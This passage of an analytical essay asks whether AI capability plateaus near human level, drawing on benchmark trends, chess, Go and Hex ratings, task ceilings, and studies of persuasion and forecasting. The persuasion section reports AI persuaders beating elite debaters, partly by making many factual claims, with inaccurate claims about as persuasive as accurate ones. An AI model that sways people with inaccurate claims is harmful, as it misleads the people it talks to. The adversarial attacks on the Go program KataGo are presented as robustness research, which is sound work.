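Progress may even have sped up before that. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Ho and colleagues found a similar break with an automatic test for acceleration, but the test falsely detected acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none. They did not test how well it would detect a slowdown.

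Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the index, a combined mathematics score and a measure called the time horizon. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, rose at a steady rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

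METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 but could establish only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

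To find a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends mostly on the curve the researchers chose. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If later models cluster around 16 hours, the tasks will be the likely reason, and a much higher figure for one model will be weak evidence of a leap in capability.

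### Tests that run out

The same problem has arisen more quickly with other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out unfamiliar interactive environments. According to the Chinese news site QbitAI, the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score was about 5 percent when the test launched in July 2025. The best ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.5 percent when that test was released in March 2026.

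GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the software used to run the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the model scored 99.9 percent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what it remembers. It scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, which makes models easier to compare. Judged by the lower score, the test still has room to measure progress, while FrontierMath Tier 4 has almost none.

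A test near its maximum score can make steady progress look like a plateau. Take a test with a difficulty of 150 on Epoch's index and a slope of 0.3 per point. Ho and colleagues' formula then gives these scores:

| Capability | Test score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 5 percent | |
| 150 | 50 percent | 45 points |
| 160 | 95 percent | 45 points |
| 170 | 99.8 percent | 4.5 points |
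| 180 | 99.99 percent | 0.2 points |

Capability rises by the same amount each time, but anyone who looked only at the test scores would see rapid progress stop at the third row. If the test's designers had set its difficulty so that experts score about 95 percent, the scores would seem to flatten at expert level.

Faulty answer keys lower the maximum further. If 10 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect system scores about 90 percent. Where the key consists of experts' opinions, the test can rank systems in the wrong order. If the experts are right on 90 percent of the questions, a system that copies them scores 100 percent, while one that is always right scores 90. Such a test cannot show that a system is better than the experts. Mathematics tests contain errors too. Epoch's corrected version of FrontierMath, published in June 2026, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems.

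### How an index can hide a plateau

Combining many tests avoids the maximum score of any single test, as long as somebody keeps writing harder ones, but the combined score has no natural unit. Ho and colleagues concede that it is "unclear what exactly is meant" by a particular capability score. Their formula would fit equally well if they doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, so they had to choose the scale arbitrarily.

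Using a different unit could turn a straight line into a curve, although simply doubling the scale would not. The formula counts an improvement from 50 to 73 percent on a test as equal to one from 99 to 99.6 percent. The index could therefore rise steadily even if newer models did almost the same tasks as before and only failed at them less often. That improvement might matter a great deal to someone who wants to leave a machine unsupervised, but it might feel like a plateau to someone who wants the machine to do something new.

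The time horizon does have a natural unit. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon grows about 40-fold for each unit of capability, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year is the same as a horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year. Much the same evidence therefore shows linear growth on the capability scale and exponential growth in the time horizon. Neither measure shows whether intelligence itself grows linearly or exponentially.

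The choice of tests matters even more. Epoch found acceleration mostly in mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The index also draws on tests of knowledge and writing, but tests of political judgment or of managing people are hard to construct. Second Thoughts argued in late 2024 that it is easy to test whether a system can pass the bar exam but hard to test whether it can practise law, and that the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. A plateau near human level in work that is hard to test, where the plateau view seemed most plausible in the previous section, would barely affect an index of this kind.

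Small differences between scores can be misleading. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that publishes its own index, gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points in September, 6 more than its predecessor. The company's page on the model lists 57. That 4-point difference is two-thirds as large as the gain over the predecessor.

### What the sceptics predicted

Several people have argued that progress would slow or stop, and some of their predictions can now be checked. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that scaling laws describe how well models predict words rather than whether they understand, and that the laws might not hold. If read as a forecast that progress would stall, this has failed badly. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and the best models have gained about 40 points on Epoch's index since then. Marcus's view that making models larger would not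 be enough has held up better, because the fastest progress came after developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, made the best case for taking both outcomes seriously. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who joined Anthropic a week after he published the essay, recalled that six months earlier people had been saying that nothing much better than GPT-4 would appear. OpenAI's reasoning models soon proved them wrong. He then listed limits that sceptics had proposed and that language models had already partly crossed:

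- They could never learn a new task from a few examples.
- They could never do better than the text they learned from.
- They could never reason for more than a fixed number of steps.

The last limit he could think of was that language models can't produce new knowledge, though he warned that "new" is hard to define. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make any strict version of that limit difficult to defend.

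Carlini also saw signs of a plateau. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, seemed to him only slightly better than GPT-4 on almost every test, and he wondered whether developers would now spend ten times as much for each small gain. Epoch AI's figures show a somewhat larger improvement. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points higher than the original GPT-4, and GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. But the first gain took two years and the second took five months, and o1, which came out before GPT-4.5, already scored higher than it. Models without long reasoning gained only 6 points a year over this period. Pretraining still seems to improve models, but slowly, so the people who saw a slowdown in early 2025 were partly right about pretraining, though the field as a whole had not slowed.

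Carlini pointed out that physical laws explain why nobody can reach the Moon by building taller towers, but no comparable law explains why language models must stop improving at a particular point. He still expected something to get in the way of exponential growth, though he admitted he had no idea what. He asked anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to say in advance what it is and what result would change their mind.

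Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, still holds that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. His claim is hard to test in the way Carlini wanted, because current systems combine a language model with reinforcement learning, tools and search, and a sceptic can credit any success to these additions. Even if LeCun is right, the limit would apply to only one design, and he expects others to go further. Marcus disputed in September that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. He could easily be right even if progress hasn't plateaued.

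Ord's prediction is more specific. He expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forecast fits his argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient, and it is reasonable given the evidence that the cheap early growth of reinforcement learning is ending. Because it concerns 2027 and later, evidence up to late 2026 could not have refuted it.

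Epoch's index should be able to detect a slowdown in capability growth. If progress halved from 14 to 7 points a year, the best model would be 7 points below the old trend after a year. That would be fairly clear, since recent scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way. But slower growth in effective compute could cause a similar slowdown. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, a drop from tenfold to fourfold yearly growth in compute would reduce progress from 14 points a year to about 8. A slowdown would therefore be evidence of a ceiling on capability only if effective compute had kept growing as fast as before.

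## What happened when machines passed humans in games?

General AI systems reached human level too recently to show much about what happens beyond it, but games offer a longer record. The best chess programs played like beginners in the 1950s and have been stronger than any person for about 20 years. If machines tend to stall near human level, the ratings of chess programs should have leveled off near those of the best human players.

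### Elo ratings

Most of this record uses Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If player A has a rating of $R_A$ and player B a rating of $R_B$, A's expected score per game is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 rating points predicts a score of 64 percent. A lead of 400 predicts 91 percent, or about 10 game points for every 1 the opponent gets. Each further 400 multiplies that ratio by ten, so a lead of 800 predicts about 100 to 1.

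Ratings are meaningful only within a group of players who have played each other. CCRL, a group that tests chess engines, keeps separate lists for different forms of the game. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (28th February)* (2026) lists the engine Stockfish 18 at 4103 points in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (18th July)* lists it at 3827 in another variant, Chess324. The rating system also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, and it turned out to fail in Go as well.

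### Chess

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts human chess ratings between about 800, for a beginner, and 2882, the record Magnus Carlsen set in 2014. The first complete chess program, from about 1957, probably played at around 800, though this estimate comes from a chart without sources. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player. AI Impacts therefore concludes that computers passed the best humans in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave the program Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2902. By this measure, computers took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level.

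*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a blog post, extends the Swedish record back to 1984, and *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) adds a later figure.

| Year | Best program | Rating | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 31 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 58 |
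| 2020 | Leader in July | 3558 | 47 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3610 | 18 |

Chess engines' ratings rose almost as fast in the 14 years after they passed the best human players as in the 22 years before. Growth clearly slowed only after 2020, when engines were nearly 700 points above the best human. The blog post dates the crossing to 2005, but the exact date is uncertain because people and programs rarely play each other. The date also depends on thinking time, since strong players with days to consider each move could look further ahead than early engines.

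The median person plays chess no better than a beginner, so by that standard chess programs reached human level almost as soon as they existed. They then took half a century to get from beginner to champion level. A test of only whether a machine could beat the world champion would have shown no change for 40 years, although the programs were improving throughout.

Chess programs kept improving because hardware got faster and algorithms got better. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, another blog post, compared versions of Stockfish from different years at different speeds. It attributes 30 to 50 percent of about a decade's progress to hardware and the rest to algorithms.

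### Go and AlphaZero

Go programs took over 30 years to advance from beginner level to beating the best human players. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs were better than beginners by 1987. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. In October a new version won 89 of 100 games against the May version, a lead of about 360 Elo points. Grace reasons that if the May version could have won just over 11 percent of a long series against Ke Jie, the October version would have won more than half.

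Machines can also cross the human range much faster. AI Impacts (2020) found that image classifiers took three years to improve from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero crossed the range of human skill in hours. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started it from random play, with no knowledge of each game except the rules. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position, gives each move a probability and predicts the result of the game. A search then explores possible continuations, mostly those that the network rates highly or that have turned out well so far. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone would. After AlphaZero plays a game against itself, training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict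 the actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then the champion chess program, after four hours of training. It overtook Elmo, the champion at shogi (Japanese chess), in under two hours. In Go, it passed an earlier version of AlphaGo after eight hours. If there was a barrier at human level, it held AlphaZero up for less than an afternoon. The fully trained versions then played matches of 100 games each:

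| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

These short times included an enormous amount of practice. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), AlphaZero played about 20 million games of chess in the first four hours and 44 million in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000.

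### Hex, up to perfect play

Chess engine ratings show progress over time, but not how that progress depends on computation or how close the engines are to perfect play. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured both in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex gets harder as the board gets larger, and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9.

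Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. He saved copies at different stages of training and rated them by playing about 700 million games between them, with perfect play set at 0 Elo. Each network improved along an S-shaped curve and then levelled off, but larger networks could reach higher levels. Once there was enough computation to improve on random moves, the best rating on an $n$ by $n$ board was roughly

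$$\text{Elo} = 510\log_{10}C - 430n - 4400$$

where $C$ is the number of FLOP used in training. The rating rose along this line until it reached 0, and there it stopped, because no player can do better than perfect play.

Ten times as much computation therefore added about 500 points. Perfect play on the 9 by 9 board took about $10^{16}$ FLOP, and each step up in board size required about seven times as much. If this continued up to 19 by 19, far beyond the boards Jones tested, perfect play would take about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The largest AI training runs of 2024 used much more.

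Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when a network found a key insight, but it rose smoothly. He didn't rate human players, so the study doesn't show where they would fall on the line. But between random and perfect play, the line lacks the flat stretch that would appear if networks had stalled at some human-like level. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results by Neumann and Gros for the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

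In Hex, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. The same would happen if each player drew a quantity of random numbers proportional to its computation and the highest number won. Jones suggests that skill at the game might consist of having more strategies to choose from, though he admits that the match could be a coincidence.

These results fit the logarithmic case described earlier. But a gain of 500 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 18, so the odds grow slightly faster than the computation. Returns to computation at Hex therefore look steeply diminishing when measured in rating points, but not when measured in the odds of winning.

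### Why the best chess engines draw

Chess is too large for anyone to check a move against perfect play, but draws give some idea of how close the engines are to playing perfectly. Most experts believe that chess ends in a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. In a match reported in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, Stockfish 18 played 3,000 games against Leela, an engine that uses AlphaZero's approach. The engines drew 73 percent of the games, and Stockfish scored 50.7 percent overall, a lead of only 5 Elo points.

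Draws became more common as engines improved. In *CCRL draw percentage?*, a user called Dan Cooper calculated from CCRL's games that equally strong engines drew 47 percent of the time in 2007 and 58 percent in 2012. More thinking time also reduces the advantage of moving first. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reports that White scored 54.1 percent in AlphaZero's games against itself at the end of training. White scored 51.8 percent with one second per move and 50.8 percent with one minute per move.

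If perfect play leads to a draw, even a perfect player can beat an engine only when the engine makes a losing mistake. Suppose the engine loses 10 percent of its games against a perfect player and draws the rest. The perfect player then scores 55 percent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. If the engine improves until it loses 2 percent of the games, the lead shrinks to 7 points. Ratings therefore have to flatten as engines approach perfect play, no matter how much more intelligent the next engine is.

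A chess player can make many small mistakes and still draw, so frequent draws don't prove that an engine always finds the best move. To expose such mistakes, testers start games from positions that give one side a clear advantage, and have two engines play each position twice, switching sides. Two perfect players would always split the pair evenly. The top engines sometimes don't, so at least one of them must still be making mistakes.

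Another option is to ignore draws, as users suggest in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*. Stockfish won 422 games against Leela and lost 382, which would put it 17 points ahead instead of 5, still a small lead. On the Chess324 list that Banks published in July 2026, 22 engines are within 122 points of each other. They may all be near the same limit, although engines built in similar ways would also have similar ratings.

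AI Impacts wrote in 2020 that it knew of no particular upper bound to chess performance. It now seems likely that there is one, and that the best engines are fairly close to it in games from the normal starting position. This is a task ceiling, the best performance possible on a task, however intelligent the performer. The ceiling set by the rules of chess is at least 700 Elo points above the best human, who would score less than 2 percent against a player at that level.

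### How amateurs beat superhuman Go programs

Engines that draw with each other could still share a weakness that neither can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports such a weakness in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. In Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture groups of opposing stones by surrounding them completely. The researchers trained a second program by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose replies it could calculate in advance.

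The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely. The team then trained a new attacker against the protected version, using 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's own training. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

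This attacker won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Yet human amateurs beat the attacker easily. A 97 percent score implies a lead of about 600 Elo points over KataGo, so under the Elo system the amateurs should be stronger than KataGo too.

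People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the attacker's games and, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90 percent of their online games. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. But it took a machine to find the trick. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

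KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker, but not retrained ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The team trained new attackers against each defence:

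| Defence | Attacker's win rate at 65,536 search steps per move |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | 56 percent |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42 percent |
| Vision transformer | 78 percent |

All three attackers still relied on rings of stones. The variations look much alike to a person, and a novice can quickly learn to defend against them. The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, one new attacker won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only meets opponents that play as it does is unlikely to explore strange positions.

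The attacks show that Go programs are still a long way from perfect play, which no opponent could exploit. They also show that a system can be far above human level on average and below it in unusual situations. These weaknesses matter most when someone is looking for them, as in computer security, and less when failed attempts can be ignored, as when a mathematician wants a proof. The attacks aren't evidence of a ceiling at human level, but they do show that a rating based on ordinary opponents can badly overstate how reliable a system is.

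### How far games generalise

AlphaZero's method works in several games, but what a network learns in one doesn't carry over to the others. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi or chess can't play Go well. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so its results show three narrow systems passing human level rather than a single general system.

Games are also unusually easy to practise. The rules never change, a computer can simulate a whole game with very little computation, and the final position shows who won. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million training games had been an experiment that took a day, a single laboratory would have needed 120,000 years, and a thousand laboratories would have needed 120 years. A system that learned as much from each trial as a scientist does would need far fewer trials, but AlphaZero doesn't show that machines can learn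 that efficiently.

Games are a good guide to tasks that share these features. Mathematics with a proof checker and programming with automatic tests nearly do, and AI systems have improved quickly in both. Games are a much weaker guide to running a company or designing a drug, where trials are slow and costly and the results can be hard to judge. Machines might stall near human level in such work for reasons that never arise in chess. Given the history of games, though, they are unlikely to stall there just because human level is itself a limit.

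## Which problems leave little room for greater intelligence?

The best chess engines now draw most of their games with each other, probably because they are close to a task ceiling far above the best human players. Other tasks may have much lower ceilings. If skilled people already did most useful work nearly as well as possible, machines would seem to stop improving near human level, however intelligent they became.

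### Solved games

Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, and a child can learn to play it perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so a superintelligence couldn't beat a child who plays perfectly. It could get better results than the child only against imperfect players, by choosing moves that make their mistakes more likely.

Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that perfect play leads to a draw. They had worked out the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion, and then searched forward from the start of the game until enough lines of play reached those positions to prove the draw. Yampolskiy gives checkers as an example of a task that leaves no room for improvement once someone has found the best moves.

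People were already close to perfect play in checkers. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost only seven serious games between 1950 and his death in 1995, two of them to a computer. In chess, which uses the same board, the best humans are at least 700 Elo points below perfect play. Experts had studied both games for centuries, so a long history of study doesn't show that people are close to the best possible performance.

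### Chaos and the weather

A weather forecaster knows the rules well enough but can't measure the starting position exactly. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast begins with an error $\delta_0$ that grows at a rate $\lambda$, it becomes useless when the error reaches some size $\Delta$, after a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

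When errors in a forecast grow exponentially at rate $\lambda$, making the initial measurements ten times as accurate always extends the forecast by the same amount, $\ln 10/\lambda$. If errors double every two days, this is 6.6 days. Measurements a million times as accurate would extend the forecast by only 40 days.

The atmosphere may be even less predictable than this. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who founded the modern study of chaos, argued in 1969 that errors grow faster in small swirls of air than in large ones. In a standard model of turbulence, each time the size of a swirl halves, the time an error needs to spread to swirls twice as large falls to about 63 percent. If the last and slowest of these steps takes a time $T_1$, even an error that starts in the tiniest swirls reaches the largest within

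$$T_1(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + \dots) \approx 2.7\,T_1$$

If $T_1$ were five days, no improvement in measurement could extend forecasts beyond about two weeks. This is close to the usual estimate of about 15 days, reported in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

Work with machine learning suggests that this limit may not be final. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington used GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind had trained on past weather, to look for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. Small corrections to the recorded conditions cut the error of ten-day forecasts by 86 percent on average, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

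Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the later weather to find the corrections. When they put the same corrections into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by 21 percent at most. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from compensating for GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig had earlier found that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. If GraphCast has the same flaw, it may be easier to predict than the real atmosphere. The two-week limit is less certain than it was, but the evidence for useful 30-day forecasts is weak.

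In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, a blog essay written partly with AI help, Raye extends the argument about weather to ecosystems and economies. The argument may be right about prediction, but people don't always need to predict a system to control it. A central bank can respond to inflation month by month without knowing what prices will be in ten years, and a more intelligent one might respond better.

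### Undecidable and hard problems

Mathematics also sets limits that no intelligence can pass. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second one that used it to predict whether the second program itself would stop, and then did the opposite. The prediction would always be wrong. Walsh counts undecidable problems like this among the limits on AI, but they are just as impossible for people, so they give no reason for a ceiling at human level. Yampolskiy adds that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them, since there are solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

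Raye draws a stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. He argues that one superintelligence could predict another only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running it. This goes too far, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Engineers regularly prove facts about particular programs, for example that a piece of aircraft software will never divide by zero.

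Other problems seem to take an impractical amount of computation to solve. Suppose a planner has to make a series of yes-or-no choices that together satisfy a list of conditions, and knows no better method than trying every combination. A computer that tests $10^{18}$ combinations a second can handle 84 choices in a year, and one a billion times faster can handle 114.

Most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case, but nobody has proved it. OpenAI's unconfirmed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would refute a strong version of this belief, and Genewein and colleagues mention another candidate disproof, by Anthropic's Claude. If either is correct, the worst cases are easier than most experts thought, though they may still be far too hard to solve in practice.

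These results concern the worst case, and typical cases can be much easier. One hard problem is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In 2006 David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists, even though the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Their program used the structure of the problem to rule out enormous numbers of routes at once. Encryption is the main exception, because its designers choose keys at random so that nearly every case is hard.

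Route planning may leave little room for greater intelligence because existing methods are so good. If a delivery company's software already finds routes within 1 percent of the shortest, a superintelligence can shorten them by no more than 1 percent. To save more money, it would have to change something else, such as the location of the warehouse.

### Experiments that take time

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. A biologist waiting for cells to grow gains little from thinking faster, just as an air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei notes that particle physicists already have more theories than their data can test, so greater intelligence might help them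 mainly by getting a larger accelerator built sooner.

Some questions can't be answered by analysing existing data. If people who take a vitamin live longer, the vitamin may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Raye points out that in many such cases both explanations fit any amount of observational data, and only an experiment can separate them. A system with every medical record might still have to run a trial of the vitamin and wait for the results.

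Suppose that a new drug takes ten years to develop, six of which go to clinical trials. If machines reduced the other four years to nothing, development would be only

$$\frac{10}{6} \approx 1.7$$

times as fast. Amodei nevertheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. For him to be right, greater intelligence would have to shorten the trials themselves or make each one more productive.

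Better drugs would make trials smaller. A standard trial needs about $16/d^2$ patients in each group, where $d$ is the size of the drug's effect compared with the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with a $d$ of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with a $d$ of 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs have only small effects, and that the first Covid-19 vaccines won approval within about nine months because they worked so well. But even a small trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia over 20 years might take 20 years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

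Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have studied how capable AI might become much more carefully than how hard particular technologies are to build. A nuclear weapon, for example, is probably harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work. Epoch AI recommends choosing a technology, assuming a certain number and quality of AI workers, and calculating how long they would need to develop it. It knows of only one such public study, in which Damon Binder found that solar power built by abundant robots could double in weeks. Without more of these studies, nobody can say how much physical delays would slow a superintelligence, and the answer probably differs greatly between technologies.

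### A prediction about human limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a poor guide to most work, because few practical tasks expose human limitations so clearly. They think that in many areas chance makes some errors unavoidable, and trained people already perform close to the best possible level.

They made this testable by naming two such areas, forecasting and persuasion. In a passage quoted in a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, they predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

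The idea of unavoidable error has an exact form in forecasting. The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is $p$, the average score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

A forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is the sum of an unavoidable part, due to the randomness of the event, and a part due to the forecaster's own error. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 percent and an expert says 60 percent. The expert scores 0.22 on average, and a perfect forecaster, who says 70 percent, scores 0.21. Greater intelligence could therefore improve the expert's average score by at most 0.01.

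But the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. A candidate may appear to have a 70 percent chance of winning to a forecaster with ordinary polls, and a 95 percent chance to one with much better polls. The unavoidable error then falls from 0.21 to less than 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore needs the further assumption that trained people already extract nearly everything useful from the available information.

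### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

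The human persuaders ranged from random members of the public to elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the proposals they thought they could argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points of persuasion beyond the control | AI's lead in points |
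|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by about 1 point, too little to rule out chance. The researchers also estimated each person's ability separately, and the highest estimate was 4 points below the AI's.

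The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

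This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since the AI doesn't seem to argue better than a champion when both write the same amount. It also suggests that people could catch up by using simple tools. The researchers banned copying and pasting, so the debaters couldn't use paragraphs they had already prepared. But typing speed is a human limitation, and if getting past it improves the results of a task, then the task's ceiling is above human level.

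Adding more claims may not make a conversation much more persuasive. Across the groups, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, and going from 12 to 37 added about 4 points. Tripling the number again would mean more than 100 claims in a conversation that typically lasts 14 minutes, and few people could take in that many.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. This is the study's closest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but giving a few pence to charity hardly goes against a person's interest the way handing their savings to a swindler would.

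The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. Participants were also paid volunteers talking by text to a stranger. The study shows that AI is better than experts at this kind of persuasion, but not that it could change people's minds permanently or talk them into something harmful.

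### Forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that its professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI models, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. Its seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, asks people and AI systems to forecast about 50 events. Humans took the first two places in the spring Cup and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the next Cup, which ended on 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

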